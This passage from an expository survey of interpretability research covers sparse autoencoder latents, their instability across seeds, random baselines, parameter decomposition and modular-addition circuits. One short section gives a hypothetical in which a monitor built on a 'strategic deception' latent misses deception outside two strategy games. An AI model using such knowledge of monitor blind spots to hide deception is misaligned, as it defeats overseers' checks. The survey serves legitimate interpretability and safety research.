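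Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a word such as "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 along each. Both contribute equally to the activations' squared length. In a simplified autoencoder with a penalty of 0.6 on the coefficients, the best solution moves every coefficient 0.3 closer to zero and sets any smaller than 0.3 in size to zero. The word keeps a coefficient of 0.7, but only about one in 370 of the other directions keeps a nonzero coefficient. So the autoencoder could list the word and miss the rest of the reasoning, even if the network represented both.

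A representation must be able to be wrong, so finding inputs that trigger a feature by mistake does not by itself show that its label is wrong. Ma and colleagues require that a reasoning feature not respond to ordinary text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. Their standard would exclude a state that represented reasoning but mistakenly responded to such phrases. A frog's fly detector would fail a similar test if it responded to pellets thrown at the frog.

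The case for mislabelling is stronger because the errors go both ways and follow a pattern. The phrases activate the latents even when the text contains no reasoning, and the latents stay nearly inactive when the reasoning is reworded without those phrases. A label such as "phrases that introduce an explanation" fits both results without attributing any mistakes to the network.

Steering doesn't support the original label. Ma and colleagues amplified three of the latents in one model and measured its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. None of the three improved either score. They describe the changes as minimal or slightly harmful, but amplifying one latent lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Such a large drop could mean that the steering disrupted the model generally, so it isn't good evidence about reasoning.

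To show that the network misrepresents ordinary text as reasoning, researchers would need cases where the misrepresentation causes a failure, such as the network accepting an unsupported conclusion because the word "therefore" comes before it. They could then apply Harding's test by lowering the latent to its level on text without reasoning and checking whether the network stops accepting the conclusion. Ma and colleagues didn't run this test, and their results don't rule out a representation of reasoning spread over many latents.

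## Telling the network's features from products of the method

Ma and colleagues tested "reasoning" latents from particular sparse autoencoders. Other autoencoders trained on the same activations might have produced different latents. A latent that appears only under one researcher's settings is poor evidence that the network has a corresponding structure, even if its label fits well.

### What the researcher chooses

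For an activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂, a standard sparse autoencoder tries to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

These are the two penalties from the first section, on reconstruction error and on large coefficients, and λ sets the weight of the second. The directions all have length one, since the autoencoder could otherwise lower the second penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening its directions and shrinking its coefficients. Another common design, TopK, has no penalty on large coefficients. It keeps the k largest coefficients on each token and sets the rest to zero.

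The researcher chooses the number of latents, the value of λ or k, the text that supplies the activations, and the random seed, which determines the directions from which training starts. Each of these choices can change the resulting list.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of the penalty with a network that represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own direction, with all six directions at right angles. For a blue square, the network adds the "blue" and "square" directions, each with a coefficient of 1. An autoencoder with those two latents reconstructs the sum perfectly, and the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" latent also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a penalty of about 1.41λ, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one has length √2. An autoencoder with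 room for nine latents therefore gets a lower penalty by learning the nine combinations than by learning the six features the network uses.

The same saving can leave gaps in a latent. Shi and colleagues describe a case that Chanin and colleagues found in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because the latent for the word "short" already encoded its first letter. Someone who looked only at text where the first latent was active would miss the exception.

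Longer lists can also contain distinctions that aren't in the data. Makelov and colleagues (2025; also described by Shi and colleagues) ran a test on data consisting of two round clusters in a 100-dimensional space. A randomly constructed list of 1,000 latents had a lower total of error and penalty than the best list of two over a wide range of λ.

### Different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

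Each latent has a direction that it adds to the reconstruction and a set of weights that determines when it is active. Paulo and Belrose compared the two lists once by direction and once by weights, each time pairing the latents so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

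Only 42% of the latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in another run was only 0.10.

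The amount of overlap depends on the design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with shorter lists, longer training and the penalty on coefficients. In a control experiment by Leask and colleagues, two autoencoders, each with 3,072 latents, had 94% of them in common.

To measure how stable individual latents are, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other 95 autoencoders. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the lists of latents were shorter and the comparison used only the reconstruction directions. The table shows how the results varied with the autoencoder's design. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent, below which it stays inactive.

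| Design | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on coefficients | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The unstable latents mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

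But together the unstable latents occupied a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones did, and this subspace was much the same from run to run, so they weren't simply noise. The autoencoders seem to have found the same subspace and divided it differently, much as networks A and B store the same two numbers along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, but those inside it only about a quarter of the time. So a claim about the subspace can pass the seed test even if a claim about one of its latents fails.

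A latent can pass the seed test without belonging to the network. Every run has the same objective, so if the penalty favours a "blue square" latent, that latent may appear every time. Researchers have to vary something other than the seed to detect such errors.

### Longer and shorter lists

Leask and colleagues tested whether longer lists approach what they call canonical units. These would form a list that is unique, complete and atomic (no entry can be broken down into others). They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and moved latents from longer lists into shorter ones.

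Some of the moved latents improved the reconstruction, so the shorter list had been missing information. The list of 1,536 had 657 latents with no close match in the list of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". On text where this latent was active, squared error was 22% higher than on other text for the shorter list and 13% higher for the longer list. Other latents made the reconstruction worse when added, because the shorter list already covered the same information, but they could replace similar latents in that list.

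To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of the first. The second had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

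This is good evidence that long lists contain combinations of entries found in shorter ones, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents Einstein. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, the test did not use activations or interventions. A genuine Einstein feature would also overlap with a feature for scientists if the network gives related things similar directions.

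### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can use the same untrained baseline for sparse autoencoders as for probes and alignment maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active.

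In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, especially among the larger models. But the scores fell to about chance in a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector. So the descriptions captured real information that a random network also passes on, such as which word is present.

In random networks, latents tended to be active on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. A good score for a latent that responds only to the word "cat" is therefore weak evidence that training produced a cat feature.

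Checking whether latents reappear across seeds detects some products of the method that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds, though the latents could still get high description scores.

### Directions that barely leave their random start

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, they gave each latent a random direction and kept it fixed. In another, they let each direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more, an angle of at most 37 degrees. They trained everything else as usual.

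That second restriction rules out almost every direction. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and calculated that a given direction has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of being within reach of even one of the random starting points. So unless the network's features happened to lie near the starting points, this autoencoder couldn't have found their directions.

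The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active per token. The probing test measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a property, such as the language of a text. In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact without changing others, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak in Paris.

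| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near their random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Automatic descriptions also scored almost as well for the directions kept near their initial values (0.88) as for fully trained ones (0.90). With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given property by chance. Such chance matches may explain the probing results.

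Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the restricted versions match trained autoencoders. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders' lead was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Shi and colleagues add that trained and restricted versions both scored near 0.5 on editing at the other two layers, so that test is not very informative there. They also cite a more demanding experiment by Makelov and colleagues, where an autoencoder with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones on the task of choosing between two names.

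These results therefore cast more doubt on the scores than on the latents. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a latent's direction belongs to the network, because a nearly random direction can also score well. Seed tests are more useful. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction nearly always has a cosine similarity below 0.2, so latents that reappear in nearly every run at a similarity of 0.7 can't just be left over from their random starts.

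People can make the same error. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated various directions in BERT. They found patterns for 80% of the single neurons and 82% of the random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. One neuron also received three incompatible descriptions based on three collections of text, so the choice of text can affect a label even when the direction stays the same.

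### Suspect latents that turn out to be real

Some latents only look like errors of the method. An autoencoder is supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, yet many are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these dense latents are a by-product of training.

"Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs" removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training tended to produce dense latents whatever the data, new ones should have appeared, but very few did. When it instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The results were similar for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense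 latents.

This is strong evidence that something in the activations gives rise to dense latents, though it supports a claim about their subspace more directly than claims about each latent. Many of the latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two latents to cover a line along which the network's activations vary in both directions. The division into two latents therefore comes from the method, even though the line belongs to the network.

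Sun and colleagues also found a pair of latents that was hard to interpret from the text that activated it, but whose activity closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty, and the change was much smaller when the researchers froze the factor by which the model rescales its activations. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence. The pair had no good label even though the network used its direction, whereas Heap and colleagues had found latents with good labels in networks that had learned nothing.

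Another pair of latents seemed to track whatever the current topic was. In one text the two latents corresponded to facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another to healthcare and a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along this pair's direction, a language model judging the results could nearly always match them to one of the two topics if it was given examples from the same text. Given examples from other texts, it found 71% of cases unclear. The direction may therefore be real even though what it represents changes from text to text, in which case no single label would fit it.

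### When the directions can be recovered

The tests so far compare lists with each other. Identification, one of the six strengths of claim, concerns whether activations contain enough information to determine the right list. Suppose again that h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where the w are the true directions and the f are the feature values. The directions are identified if, under the stated assumptions, all lists that explain the data equally well differ only in the order, sign and scale of their entries.

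These exceptions are unavoidable because the sum stays the same if we reorder its terms, double a direction and halve its value, or reverse the sign of both, as in (−f₁)(−w₁) = f₁w₁.

We may be able to read a feature's values from the activations only if we already know its direction. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, have perpendicular directions, w₁ and w₂, and their values vary independently along the same bell curve, centred on zero. The activations then form a round cloud, which looks the same however we rotate it. Anyone who knows w₁ can read f₁ without error by measuring how far each point lies along it. But no amount of activation data could reveal w₁, because any other pair of perpendicular directions would fit the cloud just as well. A probe can find w₁ only because its training labels supply the values of f₁.

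Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. If each of the two features is absent on most inputs, most of the points away from zero lie along one of two lines, which are the features' directions. However, if the features always occurred together with equal values, only their sum would be visible. An autoencoder's preference for sparse solutions therefore helps only if the network's features are sparse and sufficiently independent.

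Shi and colleagues review both positive and negative theorems about whether autoencoders recover the true feature directions. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that one kind of autoencoder recovers them if the activations arise in a specified way. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that, in the cases they analysed, even the best possible autoencoder recovers them only when the features are extremely sparse. To apply either result to a language model, we need to know whether its activations meet the result's assumptions, and a convincing label for a feature is not evidence that they do.

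Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, a close relative that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, though its reconstructions still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

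### One true decomposition or several

Many researchers assume that a network has one correct list of features, which better methods will find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* quotes Bereska and Gavves (2024) on "ground truth network features" and Sharkey and colleagues (2025) on "carving neural networks at their joints". Paulo and Belrose point out that the hope of using a complete list to check that a model will never lie depends on this assumption.

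The view that one list of features is correct regardless of anyone's purposes requires a claim about the network's structure. Something about the weights or activations must make the list correct. The input-output function can't, because networks with the same function can have very different hidden layers. The list must also be more than a product of the sparsity penalty, so the view implies that sufficiently good methods with different objectives would produce the same list.

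The instability of autoencoders is only weak evidence against the existence of a correct list of features. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had a correct list by construction, and most of the autoencoders still missed most of it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can settle. A better method might not have this problem.

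A stronger objection is that a trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to the list from which Korznikov and colleagues generated their data. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, no pair of axes for that circle is more correct than another, and an autoencoder can cover the circle with few latents or many. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found something similar for years in Llama 3.1 8B. The years lay along one continuous curve, but most of the autoencoders tested had some latents for a year's last digit and others for its decade. A defender of the single list can reply that the true feature is the whole circle or curve. This fits the finding that subspaces are more reproducible than latents, but it means giving up the idea that features are single directions, and it requires a rule for where one subspace ends and the next begins.

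*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* instead defends explanatory pluralism. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true division of nature. Likewise, a short list with one latent for mathematical writing and a long one with a latent for each branch of mathematics could both be good descriptions of a network. Pluralists judge a list by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the network for a given purpose. Leask and colleagues also recommend that researchers try lists of several sizes and use whichever suits the task, though they leave open whether canonical units exist.

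Pluralists need their predictions about interventions to be correct, but they don't need to claim that the network's structure singles out one list of features. Two quite different lists could both yield correct predictions. A latent that appears under only one seed could still be useful for steering the model it came from.

Usefulness may be too easy a standard to meet. Directions kept near their random start did as well as trained ones on the editing test, so by that standard alone they would be equally good features. A pluralist can reply that the test was too easy and point to the harder one, on which fixed random directions did badly. But if one list of features kept doing best as the tests became harder and more varied, the obvious explanation would be that it matches the network's structure more closely, which is what the pluralist's opponents believe.

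Pluralism also gives us no reason to hope we can check that a model will never lie, because a list of features can predict every experiment so far and still omit whatever would matter in the next one. This may be acceptable to a company that wants to detect fraud with a particular latent, since the company can measure how often the latent fails and test it again after retraining. But showing that a model has no feature for deception requires a complete list, and none of the autoencoders in these studies has produced one.

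## Tracing the feature in the weights

Even a latent that appears in every run may reflect only a pattern in the autoencoder's training text that the network doesn't use. Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in a note on whether autoencoders find the features that a model itself has learned, wants features to be a property of the weights, so that someone could recognise them without the dataset. The proposed test mixes five real latents with five invented directions with similar properties. Someone with the weights and at most one prompt should be able to tell the real latents from the invented directions.

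The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues would pass this test because their weights visibly line up with the feature directions, but language models may not. Suppose developers train a model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and a researcher then trains an autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes it. The autoencoder may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format. Heimersheim wouldn't count this as a feature of the model, because nothing in the model's training would have led it to reserve a direction for that format. Even if the researcher used the model's own training data, a latent might not be a feature of the model, since a pattern can be common in that data without the model using it.

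In Heimersheim's other example, which concerns monitoring, an autoencoder trained on a model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk finds a latent for strategic deception. But the model actually uses a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these two games happen to cluster along one direction. A monitor on that direction would miss deception outside these games.

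*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (January 2025), a post written at Apollo Research, likewise distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. In a simplified version of one of its examples, a network takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs x + y. In all the available data, y equals x², so the activations lie on a curve, and a probe could read each input's position along it. Even interventions would support the claim that the network uses this position, because swapping activations between two points on the curve always gives the output that belongs to the new position. But the output weights are (1, 1), which do not encode a curve. We can also work out from the weights what the network will do with inputs off the curve, which no experiment on the data could show.

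The weights can also reveal a direction that can't be identified from the activations alone. In another of the post's examples, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the next layer, and the output weights specify it.

One of the authors agreed in the comments on the post that this isn't a conclusive argument against working from activations. Another reader raised a difficulty for working from weights. Even if we know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. So the weights can show that a direction takes part in the computation, but we still need the inputs to label it.

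### Splitting the weights into components

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues for parameter decomposition on the grounds that if gradient descent encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Parameter decomposition methods express the weights as a sum of components, each meant to do one job.

The number h = f₁ − f₂, which stored two properties in the first section, shows the idea. Its weights split as follows:

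(1, −1) = (1, 0) + (0, −1)

When only the first property is present, the input is (1, 0), and we can delete the second component without changing h. Two copies of (0.5, −0.5) would also add up to the right weights, but the network would need both copies whenever either property was present.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for splitting a network into components. The components must add up to the network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible, which in practice means occupying few dimensions and few layers. They describe the components as steps in the network's algorithm, and suggest defining features as the properties of the input that activate particular components. On this definition, "cat or car" isn't a feature unless the network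 has machinery for that combination.

| Method | A component is | How the method decides what an input needs | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (APD), January 2025 | a complete set of weights | estimates each component's effect from gradients and keeps the strongest | toy networks |
| Stochastic (SPD), June 2025 | a rank-one piece of one matrix | removes random amounts of the pieces it predicts to be unnecessary | toy networks, slightly deeper |
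| Adversarial (VPD), April 2026 | a rank-one piece of one matrix | also searches for the most damaging removals | a language model with 67 million parameters |
| Activation-supported (ASPD), September 2026 | a rank-one piece tied to an activation feature | counts a piece as needed when its feature is active | all of GPT-2 small, and single matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters |

APD succeeded on toy networks with known mechanisms. In a network that represented 40 features in 10 dimensions, APD found a component for each feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 6% too short. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the method often needed extensive tuning to reach the right answer.

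*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses smaller components, each a rank-one piece. A piece has two vectors, u and v, and turns an activation vector x into (v · x)u, so it reads along v and writes along u. For every piece and input, a second model predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay about the same, while penalising large values of g. A piece with g = 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly and in combination with any other unneeded pieces, without changing the output much.

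This requirement rules out inventing a separate component for every training example, each giving the right output on that example alone. Such components would reproduce the network's behaviour without describing how the network works. They would pass if training always removed all the unneeded ones at once, but they fail when some of the unneeded ones remain and disturb the output.

APD and SPD, the two methods from 2025, gave different results for a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the network's input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the output weights into about 100 parts, but SPD found a single component that used all 50 dimensions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the difference to a badly chosen setting in APD, and they are probably right, since SPD's result matches the network's computations more closely. But they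 had been unsure beforehand what the correct answer was, even though they had designed the network and could read all its weights.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model into pieces. VPD removes pieces at random, but it also searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to reduce that damage.

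In the two-property example, the simplicity requirement alone gives no reason to split the weights (1, −1), because they are already rank one. If each property occurs independently on one input in a hundred, the network needs the undivided piece on 199 inputs in 10,000, and each separate piece on 100. Leaving the weights undivided therefore takes slightly fewer uses, 199 against 200. To favour splitting, VPD adds a penalty proportional to n log₂(1 + n) for a piece with n uses. That quantity is about 1,521 for the undivided piece and 1,332 for the two separate pieces combined, so splitting the weights gives a lower penalty.

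The model needed about 10,000 pieces overall and an average of 205 on each token. Many had a recognisable function. In the second layer, one piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another responds to the word "it". Attention depends on how well a query computed from one token matches a key computed from another, and these two pieces together detect "it" followed by such a verb. Most pieces in the attention layers spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer, so a search of single heads could have missed them. The researchers also changed how the model predicted emoticons by editing one piece's output direction.

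Decomposing even this small model took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as were used to train the model. Each step also required running the model several times, along with a wider transformer that predicted the importances.

The decomposition is only approximately faithful. The model's prediction error was 2.72 with every piece present, close to the original 2.71, but rose to 2.94 with only the pieces that VPD marked as having any importance. The original model had reached that level after 12% of its training. A more intensive search for damaging removals also found combinations of "unneeded" pieces whose removal wrecked the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think that complete resistance to such searches may be undesirable, because a search can exploit tiny effects that would rarely matter, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

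VPD does better than autoencoders on one of the problems described in the previous section and worse on another. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000), so the method didn't make finer and finer distinctions when more pieces were available. But different seeds gave rather different pieces. The average best match between runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation, reached 0.81 when trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions.

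*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that the weights alone don't determine which components are mechanisms the model uses. The paper's method, ASPD, splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces, ties each piece to one feature of the activations, and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output on real inputs. In one test, a language model had to find the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same piece. For one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time with ASPD's pieces and 20% of the time with VPD's, where guessing would also give 20%.

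ASPD also helped trace how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. A piece in an early attention head writes the information that a name has occurred before, and pieces in a later head read it. Deleting two pieces from the later head's weights greatly weakened the attention pattern that the task depends on. This comes close to tracing a feature in the weights, because it identifies a part that writes the feature, a part that reads it and an edit that breaks the connection.

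However, ASPD does this by bringing back the dependence on text that Heimersheim wanted to avoid. It can attach a piece of the weights to an activation feature that exists only because of the text. VPD also depends on text to some extent. Its pieces must add up to the real weights whatever text the researcher uses, but whether an input needs a given piece depends on the input as well as the weights. Parameter decomposition therefore only partly meets Heimersheim's demand.

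### How a small network adds

In a small enough network, researchers can trace features through the weights by hand. In the best-studied case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113 (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). This is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

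The network also works with something like clock faces. Its embedding, the table of weights that turns each number into a vector, places the numbers around several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the coordinates

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.

With k = 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other on the circle, while with k = 41, each number is 41 steps on from the one before. The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies.

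These features would pass Heimersheim's test. Anyone who breaks the embedding table down into waves will see a few frequencies stand out, without running the network, so an invented frequency would be easy to spot.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over its frequencies. Each cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. A single circle isn't enough, since with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With k = 41 the same mistake scores −0.65.

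The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of a and b, but the scores require those of a + b. The middle layer, a feed-forward layer of ReLU neurons, has to compute the second set from the first, and researchers have given three explanations of how it does this.

The original explanation was that the layer multiplies, using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Nanda and colleagues checked the layer on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and multiplication described its results well. But they didn't explain how neurons that only add up their inputs and cut off negative values could multiply.

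One of the authors later suspected that the neurons used squares, since

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

For 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Squaring is a function of one variable, so a few ReLU neurons can approximate its curve with straight segments. This would have filled the gap in the original explanation while leaving the multiplication in place.

The explanation that held up involves no multiplication of this kind. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that each neuron has its own phase φ, an angle that shifts its waves. The neuron takes in cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), applies the ReLU, and adds the result to the score of each answer c with the weight cos(wc + 2φ). Over many neurons with evenly spread phases, the total approximates an integral over φ, once around the circle:

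∫ ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This works because the two cosines add up to a single wave, 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). The ReLU keeps only the positive half. A wave with its negative half cut off contains a smaller wave of twice the frequency, and doubling w(a + b)/2 gives w(a + b), the required angle. The output weights, with their doubled phase, pick out this smaller wave.

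Five neurons are enough to show this on an ordinary clock face, where w is 30 degrees. The table shows the calculation for 7 + 8 and the score for the answer 3.

| Phase φ | Input to the neuron | After the ReLU | Weight for answer 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| 144° | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.95 | 1.81 |
| 216° | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.95 | −0.29 |
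| 288° | −1.72 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 1.01. The same calculation gives 0.86 for the answer 2 and 0.89 for the answer 4, so 3 has the highest total. On this scale, the exact integral would give 1.02 for 3 and 0.89 for both 2 and 4.

We can also look for the doubled phase in the weights, one neuron at a time. Yip and colleagues used this structure to bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights, without trying every pair of numbers.

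All three explanations start from the same features and end with the same scores. A 2023 report that the network has a feature for cos(wa) would still be correct, although the explanation of what the next layer does with that feature has changed completely. An accurate list of features leaves open the other half of Marr's algorithmic level, the steps. Yip and colleagues, however, studied a slightly different design, in which the attention layer always weights the two numbers equally. Their result corrects the multiplication explanation for that design but doesn't prove that the original 2023 network integrates in the same way.

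### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that the difference in design matters. They found two algorithms in networks trained on modular addition, and both begin by placing the numbers on circles.

The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles. On a clock face, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 90, the position of 3. Nanda and colleagues had described this algorithm earlier.

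The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, and the midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on this one line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 4 have another line, 15 degrees further round, and together the lines cut the circle into slices. To find the sum, the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

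This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, as 0 and 6 are, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in the integral reflects this, shrinking to zero as the numbers approach opposite points. The Clock doesn't have this weakness, but a Pizza network has to compensate by using other circles, on which the same two numbers are closer together.

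Small changes to the architecture or the random starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran both at once. The tests from earlier sections could easily miss this difference, because both kinds of network share the feature but use it differently. A probe for a number's position on a circle would succeed on both. An intervention that replaced the embedding of 7 with that of 9 would also succeed on both, since each network would then add 9.

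In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The modulus 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use in this way. But each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on it, and a few circles with different frequencies leave only one candidate. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks, including ones with several hidden layers. They also predicted from it that the number of frequencies these deeper networks need grows only with the logarithm of the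 modulus, and their experiments confirmed this.

The two papers are compatible once we say how finely we are describing the networks.

| Description | Clock and Pizza |
|---|---|
| adds two numbers and takes the remainder | the same |
| narrows down the answer on several circles and combines the results | the same |
| combines the two numbers on each circle by adding angles, or by taking a midpoint | different |
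| uses particular frequencies, and neurons with particular phases | can differ even between two Clocks |

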